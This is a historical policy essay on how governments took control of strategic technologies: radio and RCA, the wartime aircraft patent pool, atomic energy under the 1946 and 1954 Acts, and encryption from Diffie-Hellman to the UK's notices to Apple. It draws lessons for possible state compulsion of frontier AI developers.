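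Two naval officers, Admiral William Bullard and Lieutenant Commander Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's managers in New York on April 7 and 8, 1919. They appealed to the managers' patriotism, and Bullard told Owen Young, the company's lead negotiator, that Wilson himself was concerned. General Electric broke off its talks with Marconi.

General Electric turned away its only large buyer partly because the officers had promised to help set up an American operating company that would buy the alternators. The company would have a federal charter and a privileged position in long-distance radio. But the officers had no authority to promise this. Daniels still wanted government ownership, and he would neither sign the draft charter nor send it to Congress. That left General Electric without a large buyer for a machine it expected to be obsolete within a few years.

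The Navy also made threats. On July 15 Hooper told Young that the alternator at New Brunswick, New Jersey, would not be there when American Marconi got its station back. Without it, commercial radio traffic with Europe would stop. He added that the Navy might side with a competitor in General Electric's dispute over vacuum tube patents. Young had already told American Marconi that "even an office boy or a clerk" in Washington could halt one of General Electric's deals, because the company did so much business with the government. Aitken suspects this was partly an excuse for having walked out of the earlier negotiations.

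Hooper advised Young to go ahead without the charter, and General Electric did. American Marconi could not resist, because it had sold its coastal stations and the Navy was determined to keep modern transmitters away from it. According to Howeth, its British parent feared that Congress would ban all foreign control of radio. On September 5 the parent sold General Electric 364,826 shares, worth roughly $1.6 million at that spring's market price.

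The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on October 17, 1919, and absorbed American Marconi's business in November. General Electric knew how to build radio equipment but not how to run a radio service, so it kept American Marconi's staff and made their chief, Edward Nally, president. RCA's rules required American directors and limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting shares. They also let the government take part in the company's affairs, and Bullard began attending board meetings in January 1920. On March 1 the government returned the long-distance stations to private hands. The Marconi stations went to RCA, which opened its transatlantic service the same day.

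The Navy had secured American ownership, which Hooper had wanted most, but not lasting control over what the company did. As early as July 1919, Bullard had agreed that General Electric could sell alternators to British Marconi after all, in return for an agreement on sharing traffic. By the end of 1920 Hooper was complaining that people at RCA were determined to monopolise radio equipment. RCA would not sell vacuum tubes to competing ship-radio services, and it refused to exchange patent licences with the government. The Federal Trade Commission later found that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the industry, as Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported. By then RCA controlled about 2,000 patents, according to the magazine Radio Broadcast.

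### The aircraft patents

The dispute over aircraft concerned the right to build them. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covered their method of keeping an aeroplane balanced from side to side by twisting the wings while using the rudder. Their rival Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps instead, but in 1914 a federal appeals court held that these infringed the patent. Curtiss went on building aircraft and had patents of his own, including some on seaplanes. Another manufacturer might therefore need permission from both the Wrights' side and Curtiss, and risked a lawsuit without it.

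In December 1916 Wright-Martin, the company that by then owned the Wright patent, asked other manufacturers for 5 per cent of the price of each aircraft, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The Army and Navy, almost the only large customers, would have ended up paying much of this. On March 4, 1917, Congress set aside $1 million to acquire basic aircraft patents by purchase, condemnation (compulsory purchase with compensation) or other means.

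This made holding out riskier for the patent holders. Previously, a company that disliked the terms could keep its patent and sue infringers. Now the government could take the patent and leave the parties to argue about its value, so an owner that refused a deal might lose control over its rivals without getting a better price. Condemnation had drawbacks for the government too, so both sides could do better with a deal. Officials would have had to decide which patents were essential and defend a valuation for each, just as they were trying to order thousands of aircraft.

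In July 1917, with help from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, the manufacturers formed an association whose members could use one another's aeroplane patents. Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. The payments to each company would end when it had received $2 million or its patents had expired. After public criticism, the members halved both the fee and the $2 million limits.

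Wright-Martin's original demand would have come to $350 on a $7,000 aircraft, so its $135 share of the pool's fee was a large reduction. But Congress voted $640 million for military aviation in the same month, and Wright-Martin would reach its ceiling after about 14,800 aircraft. The two ceilings together were four times the sum Congress had set aside for buying patents. The owners accepted a lower rate on far more sales, and they kept their patents. The pool lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department ended it through an antitrust settlement.

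Historians disagree about how severe the deadlock was. Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue in *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up* that the patents had not held up production, and that the government used its power as the dominant buyer to force royalties down. If they are right, the threat of condemnation served mainly to get a lower price, and the pool did less to rescue the industry than the traditional account suggests. On either view, the threat worked without the government having to condemn the patents. It is hard to say how much of the reduction in royalties came from the threat and how much from the prospect of huge orders, because the manufacturers faced both at once.

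### What carries over to AI developers

Radio supports part of the argument that higher stakes lead to compulsion. The government took over the stations almost immediately after the United States entered the war, even though the Navy had been a satisfied customer. But the takeover ended with the emergency that had justified it. American ownership of the industry lasted, and officials achieved that through a private company they had helped set up using promises and threats. The aircraft patent pool also outlived the war by decades, probably because its members found it useful.

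Both cases involved things that are fairly easy to take over. The Navy had its own radio operators and could run a station the day after its owners left. A patent is a legal right that an owner can transfer by signing a document. New technology was harder to get this way. General Electric's advantage was mostly design skill and manufacturing experience, so the Navy could not have obtained it by buying the company's patents, as it had bought Federal Telegraph's.

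The U.S. Navy seems to have understood this at the time. Its *History of Engineering During the World War* records that it relied on the engineers of existing firms for new equipment because building its own organisation would have been too slow. Even its best station of the war, at New Brunswick, used General Electric's alternator. When the fighting ended, the companies wanted to stop work on transmitting tubes because they saw no civilian market. By Hooper's account, only a special appropriation and new government orders kept the work going.

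A frontier developer's model weights and the computers that run them are something like a radio station, and a government could take them over. The developer also has something like General Electric's laboratory, which the Navy never tried to seize. The alternator's short life suggests how much the laboratory matters. The alternator was the best transmitter in the world in 1919, but vacuum tubes were ready to replace it by 1922. A government that had seized every alternator would still have needed the laboratory's cooperation to get the tubes.

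## Atomic energy, 1939 to 1954

People cite atomic energy most often as the precedent for state control of AI. By the end of 1946 the US government owned every large plant for making bomb material, all the material and most of the patents, and the law made related technical information secret by default. But the government had obtained little of this by compelling private companies. It had paid for most of the work itself and got nearly everything else by purchase and contract.

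### Inventors and their patents

The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934. He wanted the idea kept secret, so he offered it to the British government for free. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned him down on October 8, 1935, and the Admiralty accepted the following February. Few people thought the patent was worth having. The archive calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb, but that overstates what he had done. Nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938, and the patent described neither a bomb nor a reactor that would have worked.

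The American government was much more deliberate. According to the Army's own history of the Manhattan District, which ran the Manhattan Project, the president issued a directive to control the project through patents. The Army then added a clause to its contracts assigning all inventions to the government. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, explained that "all personnel engaged in the work, both scientific and industrial" had to sign over their rights. Picker (2014), who quotes him, points out that a patent would hardly stop an enemy from building a bomb, and agrees with the historian Alex Wellerstein that the aim was to control the field after the war. According to a report carried by WVIA (2008), a public broadcaster, there was also a worry that scientists who owned patents might use them to control what the government did with their inventions.

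Inventors who had made their discoveries before the government began funding the research had more bargaining power. Szilard fought the project over payment for his work on chain reactions. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had patented a way of slowing neutrons that most uses of atomic energy turned out to need. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) describes the argument over royalties that followed, during and after the war.

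### Buying uranium

The richest uranium ore in the world came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which belonged to a Belgian company, Union Minière. Uranium was used mostly to colour ceramics, and demand was so low that the company had closed the mine in 1937 with thirty years' supply in stock. In 1940 the company's director, Edgar Sengier, shipped about 1,250 tons of ore to a warehouse on Staten Island, New York, because he feared that Germany would take over the Congo.

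Sengier then had trouble finding a buyer. According to the National Park Service, he suggested the uranium to a State Department official, who wanted cobalt. In September 1942 Kenneth Nichols, the Manhattan Project's second in command, learned of the ore through an application to ship some of it to Canada. Nichols went to Sengier's office, where they wrote an eight-sentence agreement on a legal pad. The United States would buy the ore on Staten Island and have first claim on another 3,000 tons in the Congo.

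The government could have threatened Sengier, since the ore was on American soil and the head of the wartime research office had asked the Army a week earlier to impose export controls on uranium. But Sengier wanted to sell, and the terms look commercial. A Department of Energy summary of the contracts lists nearly pure uranium oxide at $2.05 a pound, the ordinary price in 1941. Under most of the contracts, the company kept the radium in its ore, which was then more valuable than the uranium. One contract required the government to pay $12 for every milligram of radium it failed to recover.

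Reopening the mine took longer. Officials could not requisition a mine in an ally's colony, so they had to negotiate with Sengier and the Belgian government in exile. Talks began in the autumn of 1943, and the parties signed a contract a year later. The agreement also financed the development of nuclear energy in Belgium.

Canada went further and took over Eldorado, the company that mined and refined the country's uranium. The government first secretly bought out one of the founders at C$1.25 a share, when the market price was 40 cents, and its agents spent the next eighteen months buying more shares. In January 1944 it announced that Eldorado was now a state company and that the remaining shareholders would receive C$1.35 a share, slightly more than the last market price but considerably less than many of them had paid. This is much closer to the nationalisation people have in mind for AI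 than anything the United States did to a company during the Manhattan Project.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

The project also needed someone to build and run reactors that would make plutonium, and General Leslie Groves, its director, thought only the chemical company DuPont could do it. On October 31, 1942, he told its managers that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They hesitated, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, an Energy Department history, because the physics was far outside their experience and they were already short of technical staff. After a week's review, DuPont's engineers thought regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. According to the Nuclear Museum, only a call from President Roosevelt persuaded the company's president.

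DuPont had sold explosives to the Allies in the First World War, and critics had called it a "merchant of death" ever since. Its managers therefore refused any profit. The government would pay all the costs and a fixed fee of one dollar, which Groves wrote in his memoir was included "for purely legal reasons". Government auditors later objected that DuPont had received the whole dollar before the contract had run its full term.

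The deal was less one-sided than the fee suggests. DuPont gave up profit and patents, but the government took on all the losses and liabilities of an unusually dangerous job, and Roosevelt initialled a letter approving this. DuPont also insisted on complete control of design, construction and operation. Groves was glad to agree, since this saved him from coordinating the three himself, but it put the project's own scientists in a subordinate role.

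DuPont could also leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement for it at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and promised to stay only until October 1946. The secretary of war pleaded with DuPont's president to stay, but he declined, and General Electric took over. When the government wanted new reactors in 1950, DuPont agreed to build them only if it had full responsibility and a letter from President Truman confirming that the work mattered to national security. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company had not wanted the job and took it for another one-dollar fee.

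Landowners at Hanford had no such choice. Early in 1943 the government told about 1,500 residents that it had acquired their land under its war powers. They received small settlements and had 30 to 90 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. The Army could use the land without their help, but it needed DuPont's engineers to build a reactor there.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

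Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the Army's project. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the commission the only lawful owner of plants for producing fissionable material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that can release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. The act exempted research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could still run the commission's plants under contract, as DuPont had for the Army.

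The commission also became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. It could let others hold this material but not own it. Congress treated ore less strictly, probably because it wanted people to prospect for it. A miner could own uranium ore but needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground. The commission could offer guaranteed prices for ore, but it could also requisition the ore or condemn the land.

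Civilian uses needed a licence too, and the commission could not license private activities that produced fissionable material, except under the narrow research exception. Uranium reactors produce plutonium as they run, so this ruled out private nuclear power stations.

The patent rules depended on what an invention was for. Congress barred new patents on anything useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, and revoked existing ones. If an invention also had other uses, its owner kept the patent for those. Inventors had to report anything useful for either purpose, normally within 60 days. For important civilian inventions, the commission could require the owner to license them for a reasonable royalty, and no court could stop the licensed use. *Patents and Atomic Energy*, an article co-written by a former counsel to the Senate's atomic energy committee, explains that Congress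 banned weapons patents because a patent normally publishes the invention, and the alternative was a class of permanently secret patents.

Owners were entitled to "just compensation" for what they lost. The commission set the amount for material and property. An owner who thought it too low received half of it immediately and could sue for the rest. Claims over patents went to a board of the commission's own employees, which considered how much of the research federal money had paid for. A dissatisfied inventor could appeal to a federal court.

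The broadest provision covered "restricted data", which meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Information could therefore be secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Contractors also had to agree not to let anyone see restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person.

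In practice, the Act did more to prevent future private ownership than to take existing property. Private owners held hardly any fissionable material, and the government already owned the big plants, which moved from the Army to the commission.

### What the government gave back in 1954

The 1954 Act allowed private companies to own reactors and to use fissionable material under licence. It also relaxed the patent rules and gave industry access to technical information it needed. The government kept title to the material until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. Congress was more cautious about ownership than the administration. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, a Budget Bureau official complained to President Eisenhower about Congress's refusal to allow private ownership of the material.

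Money was one reason for the change. In his signing statement, Eisenhower (1954) said the law would eventually relieve the taxpayer of the "enormous cost" of developing atomic energy commercially and strengthen private competition. The monopoly also protected less than before, because the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949. By 1954 the United States had enough uranium for its weapons, and it also wanted to lead the world in peaceful uses of atomic energy. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes the reversal to the same Cold War calculations that had produced the restrictions.

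So the government loosened its hold on the part of the technology that might have paying customers, and kept the weapons and the secrecy.

### The Progressive case

In 1979, officials tested the limits of the secrecy rule by asking a federal court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put the article together from public sources, but the government argued that public information could become secret if someone combined it in a sufficiently dangerous way.

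In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction on March 28. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry. But he found that some of its central concepts were not public and might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He thought this was the first American injunction of its kind against a publication. Unlike the newspapers that had published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, The Progressive faced a specific statute.

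The government gave up the case after other publications printed the information. The appeals court dismissed it on October 1, and the article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. No higher court ever decided whether the government can impose secrecy on a private person's own work. The case suggests that a court may well agree to it when the stakes are high enough, but that a secrecy order achieves little once several other people have the same information.

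### How well the comparison with AI holds

The largest difference between atomic energy and frontier AI is who paid. The government funded the Manhattan Project from the start and got the patents in return. As Grogan points out, public money also supported much early AI research. But private investors and customers have paid for most of the training of frontier models, so the state has no similar claim to them. Buying out a developer would be expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. If officials took the whole company at that price under the 1946 rules, a dissatisfied owner could collect half, $190 billion, at once and sue for more. By contrast, the Manhattan Project spent less than $28 million on all its raw materials through 1946.

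There was also almost no civilian market to disrupt. Uranium was used in ceramic glazes, which American potters could do without, and nobody was yet selling nuclear power. By contrast, Anthropic alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $9 billion a year by the end of 2025. Its customers would object if the state reserved the technology for itself, and the experience of 1954 suggests that a government would come under pressure to let private firms back in even if there were no customers to object.

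The 1946 controls worked partly because they applied to something scarce. *Open-Source Nukes* (Muth, 2025) argues that the main safeguard against nuclear weapons has been the scarcity and careful guarding of fissile material, more than secrecy about how to build them. Model weights are not scarce, since anyone who has a copy can make another, and Grogan notes that they can spread around the world within hours. The chips used for training are a better equivalent of uranium, because they are expensive and a large data centre is hard to hide. But many businesses use the same chips for other things, so a government could not easily own them all. Controlling chips also would not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

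The atomic and AI cases differ less clearly in who has the knowledge. In 1939 it was "common knowledge" that fission might make a bomb possible, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a historical article. The detailed engineering came later, in a project where the government could vet the staff and owned the inventions. Even so, the American monopoly lasted only four years. With AI, several companies in at least two countries already know how to build very capable models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published many of its methods. Leading American labs also employ many foreigners, who could have trouble getting security clearances. A secrecy law could still cover the newest techniques, which fewer people know, but it would have to take effect before those people published them or left.

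All of this makes a 1946-style monopoly harder to impose on AI, but other differences make some form of compulsion more likely. The US government had the bomb before any company did, so it never had to take one from a private owner. When DuPont left Hanford, the government kept the reactors, the plutonium and the patents. A frontier developer that stops working for the military keeps its model, continues improving it for other customers, and may be able to switch off a service that soldiers already depend on. Compulsion could also do less damage to the business than it could with uranium, because the state could demand a copy of the weights and leave the developer with the original instead of taking over the company.

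The politics can also change quickly. Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress passed the 1946 Act, which placed a whole field of technology under state control, including future inventions. An AI disaster or a sudden military breakthrough might produce a similar law, although in 1946 there was no large private atomic industry to lobby against the Act.

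## Cryptography since 1976

Cryptography is the craft of writing messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. For most of the twentieth century, governments did nearly all the advanced work on it. In the United States, that work fell to the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The agency therefore had reason to dislike public research on ciphers, which might lead foreign governments to adopt better ones or show them how American systems worked.

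In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, for instance by courier. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each person a pair of keys. Anyone could lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could open it, and nobody could feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Strangers could then communicate securely. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT had a practical version, now called RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers.

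Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, but this did not stop outsiders from finding them again.

### Warnings and secrecy orders

The NSA had no general legal power over cryptographic research. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF had already looked for such a rule and found none. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), one of the officials then remarked that they would have to get a law passed. The committee found no evidence that private ideas in cryptography were secret from the moment they were conceived, as atomic data were.

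Later that year an engineers' institute received a letter warning that papers at its coming symposium might break the law on arms exports. The writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, and a Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the institute went ahead, although some professors presented their students' papers so that their universities would back them in court. The government took no action.

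The NSA did have one strong power, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. In 1978 an inventor who broke an order risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

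Inventors could seek compensation, but the House committee learned of only 29 claims filed with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Most orders fell on people who already worked with government secrets. The Patent Office issued 243 orders in fiscal 1979, and 200 of them covered applications that arrived with classification markings.

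In April 1978 the NSA obtained orders against two groups of inventors outside the agency. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device with help from an NSF grant. Carl Nicolai and two colleagues in Seattle had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios.

Davida could hardly have obeyed the order, because his department had been sending his technical report to anyone who asked, and several students were waiting in his office when he first heard of the order by telephone. His chancellor protested, newspapers across the country covered the story, and the Patent Office cancelled the order on June 15.

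The NSA had been divided over the scrambler order from the start. According to a declassified agency history, quoted in a reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the research and communications security branches thought the technique was already too widely known to suppress. The operations branch disagreed, and the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai went to the press, and Senator Warren Magnuson took up his case. In October the NSA withdrew the order, saying the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived", according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Inman later told Congress that the publicity had helped the inventors market their device.

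The NSA had the law entirely on its side in both cases, but it still backed down within six months. Inman himself pointed out a large gap in the Act, which was that there would have been no question of an order if Davida had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. Afterwards the NSA required a board of senior staff to approve any new request, and by 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. Other agencies kept using the Act, and the Federation of American Scientists reported 5,520 orders in effect in September 2014.

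### Asking researchers to cooperate

The NSA next tried money and persuasion. In 1980 it offered to fund research that Adleman had asked the NSF to support. He told the journal *Science* that he would not take its money "in the present climate", partly because he did not know what terms the NSA might set. The NSF gave him a grant in December, on condition that he hold back for up to 60 days any results that might need classifying, while officials reviewed them. When the NSF proposed the same condition for Rivest, MIT objected and negotiated different wording. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

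A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel considered making prepublication review compulsory but recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member, dissented because he expected voluntary review to lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency was seeing a good part of its work early without a legal order. But it could not stop an author who said no, and Wallerstein reports that it worried about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through. He also doubted the system would suit other fields, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers and an agency expert enough to judge their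 work.

### Encryption as a munition

Export law gave the government broader control. The State Department listed cryptographic devices as munitions and required a licence to export them or unpublished technical data about them. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that these rules were unconstitutional where they restrained scientists from disclosing their own ideas. Inman disagreed, and the rules stayed in force. Few companies had reason to object, because licensed exports of cryptographic devices came to just $1.8 million in fiscal 1979.

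By the early 1990s, ordinary software needed encryption, and the export rules had become expensive for American companies. Officials readily approved exports only of products with weak encryption, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher using spare computer time took eight days to find the key to one message encrypted by the exportable version of the Netscape browser. American companies had to either make a second, weaker version for foreigners or sell the weak version to everyone, so the export rules also held back security in the United States.

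The export rules worked badly against people who gave software away. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary users strong public-key encryption. Others posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then people all over the world were using the program.

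Printed books were exempt from the export controls, so in 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but not of a disk with the same code. Zimmermann's supporters published PGP's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer version from paper and assembled it into a working program.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public the Clipper chip, which provided strong encryption that the police could decrypt. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a retrospective by the computer scientist Matt Blaze, describes the chip as a replacement for those that ran the existing federal standard cipher. The NSA had designed Clipper's cipher and kept it classified. It used an 80-bit key, while the standard used a 56-bit key.

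The system was called key escrow, because the government held a spare key to every chip. When two devices began a call, they agreed on a session key for that call alone. The sender's chip then transmitted a 128-bit string called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained three things:

- the chip's 32-bit serial number;
- the 80-bit session key, locked with a "unit key" unique to that chip;
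- a 16-bit checksum, which let the receiving chip confirm that the field was genuine.

The chip encrypted the whole field again with a "family key" that all the chips shared. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call without a valid field. Two federal agencies each held half of every unit key.

To listen in, investigators would record the call, decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number. They would then show both agencies their legal authority, get half of the unit key from each, and combine the halves to recover the session key.

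Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card that used the system and found that he could cheat it. The weakness, described in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994), lay in the field that was supposed to guarantee investigators access. Its checksum was 16 bits long, so about one random string in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random strings on his own device until it accepted one, then send that instead of the real field. The receiving chip would accept it and decrypt normally, but investigators who opened it would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. The search was too slow for starting a telephone call but practical for email or stored files.

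The standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the design still met its basic objective and that its use was voluntary. The reply was reasonable, since criminals could more easily avoid wiretaps by encrypting a message with another program before giving it to Clipper. But that was also an argument against the whole scheme, because it would mostly catch people who had not tried to hide.

Buyers had other reasons to refuse Clipper, and most had decided before Blaze published. They could not inspect the secret cipher, they had to buy special hardware when free software would do, and the government would hold the keys. Foreign companies had no reason to want a product that let American officials decrypt their calls. AT&T had dropped plans for a telephone with the older cipher and adopted Clipper instead. The government ordered thousands of the phones to start the market, but few private customers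 bought them.

### Bernstein and the rules of 2000

The strongest legal challenge to the export rules came from Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish a cipher he had written, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence was a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. American courts seldom allow such bans.

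A federal district judge agreed with him in 1996. Meanwhile, the administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export list, but the judge struck down the new rules too. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no prompt court review.

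The government then persuaded the court to rehear the case before more judges, which meant the panel's decision no longer counted as precedent. The rehearing never happened, because in January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. Anyone could post encryption source code publicly after notifying the government. A judge dismissed the rest of Bernstein's case in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

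The case added to the pressure on officials, but it can't explain the whole retreat. The new rules also covered finished software, whose sellers would have gained little from a right to publish source code. Industry had been lobbying for years, and a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The administration's 1996 compromise had also lost its appeal. It had allowed exports with 56-bit keys if companies promised to build in a way for the government to recover the keys. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

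### The access that governments bought

While officials were losing this public argument, American intelligence was reading the secret messages of enemies and allies through Crypto AG, a private Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on internal CIA and German histories, reported that the CIA and German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The agencies made the messages readable by having the company sell weakened machines to most of its customers. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

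No order to a manufacturer could have achieved this, because customers would have stopped buying once they learned of the order. The Soviet Union and China never trusted Crypto AG and did not buy its machines. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing of the scheme.

A smaller purchase is still in dispute. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA, the security company founded by the inventors of the RSA cipher, $10 million to make a particular random number generator the default in one of its products. Encryption software uses such generators to choose keys. Researchers had shown in 2007 that whoever picked certain constants in this one might be able to predict its output, and therefore the keys. RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to include a generator it knew to be flawed and said it had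 never intended to weaken its products, but it did not deny taking the money. Both accounts could be largely true if RSA accepted payment for the default setting without asking why the NSA wanted it.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

By the 2010s a few companies controlled the security of hundreds of millions of devices. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

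On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off the phone's automatic erasure, remove the delays between passcode guesses and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. The government could not use its own software because iPhones run only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the act to make a telephone company help with surveillance, but that company already had the necessary equipment.

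Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the Act did not let a court make a company create a product it considered dangerous, and that Congress had considered such a power and not granted it. Drawing on cases like Bernstein's, it also argued that if code is speech, an order to write code compels speech. The government answered that it wanted help with one phone, that Apple could keep the software on its own premises, and that a company could not put its products beyond the reach of a warrant.

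Two weeks later a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case. The day before the California hearing, the FBI asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way to open the phone. On March 28 the FBI said it had opened the phone, and the California judge withdrew her order. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the FBI had paid $900,000. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not asked all its own specialists before going to court, and that a contractor for one of its units had nearly finished a way to open the phone.

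No appeals court ruled, and a magistrate's decision does not bind other judges, so it remains unsettled whether a government can make a company write new code. The same question would arise if a government ordered a developer to retrain a model. Once the FBI could buy what it needed, it had little reason to risk a ruling against it.

### Britain's notices to Apple

Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers give a company a "technical capability notice", a secret order to keep or build the means of helping investigators. Britain's dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that stores the keys to most of a user's iCloud data only on that user's devices, so Apple cannot hand over a readable copy of that data even under a warrant.

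In February 2025, after newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice, the company withdrew its stronger iCloud encryption from Britain, leaving users there with ordinary encryption, for which Apple holds the keys. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied. But the first demand reportedly covered Americans' data as well, and President Trump compared it to something from China. In August 2025 his intelligence director announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times then reported a second order, issued in September, which is believed to cover only British users. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that the US was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it.

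Apple's first legal claim ended when circumstances changed, and it brought a second in July 2026. The new claim disputes whether the Act gives ministers any power to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The government had refused to confirm that a notice existed, citing national security. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that position on November 19, 2026, and confirmed that the notice existed, though its contents remain secret. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the notice was lawful. According to the judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the parties expect a hearing on the main dispute in the first half of 2027.

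For now the British government has what it most plausibly wanted at home, and Apple's customers there have weaker protection than its customers elsewhere. As of late November, though, British users who had already turned the feature on still had it, because Apple had set no deadline for turning it off.

### Why control failed, and where it held

Easy copying weakened government control of cryptography more than anything else did. Prosecutors could threaten Zimmermann, but punishing him would not have removed PGP from foreign computers. Open-weight models also cannot be recalled after release, but a government that wants to restrict a closed model has only one company to deal with.

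Foreign substitutes mattered nearly as much, because a good cipher works equally well wherever someone programs it. In 2000 the American government chose a Belgian design as its new standard. A foreign AI model may be months behind the best American one, so losing access to American models harms users more than losing access to American ciphers did. But the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models gave them a reason to look for substitutes, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open-weight models as one form of insurance.

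Commercial demand turned these practical failures into a change of policy. In 1978, when hardly anyone was exporting encryption, the Justice Department called the export rules partly unconstitutional, but the government kept them for another two decades, until banks, software companies and online shops needed strong encryption. AI already has such customers, though they have less reason to object if the state wants only a copy of a model for itself.

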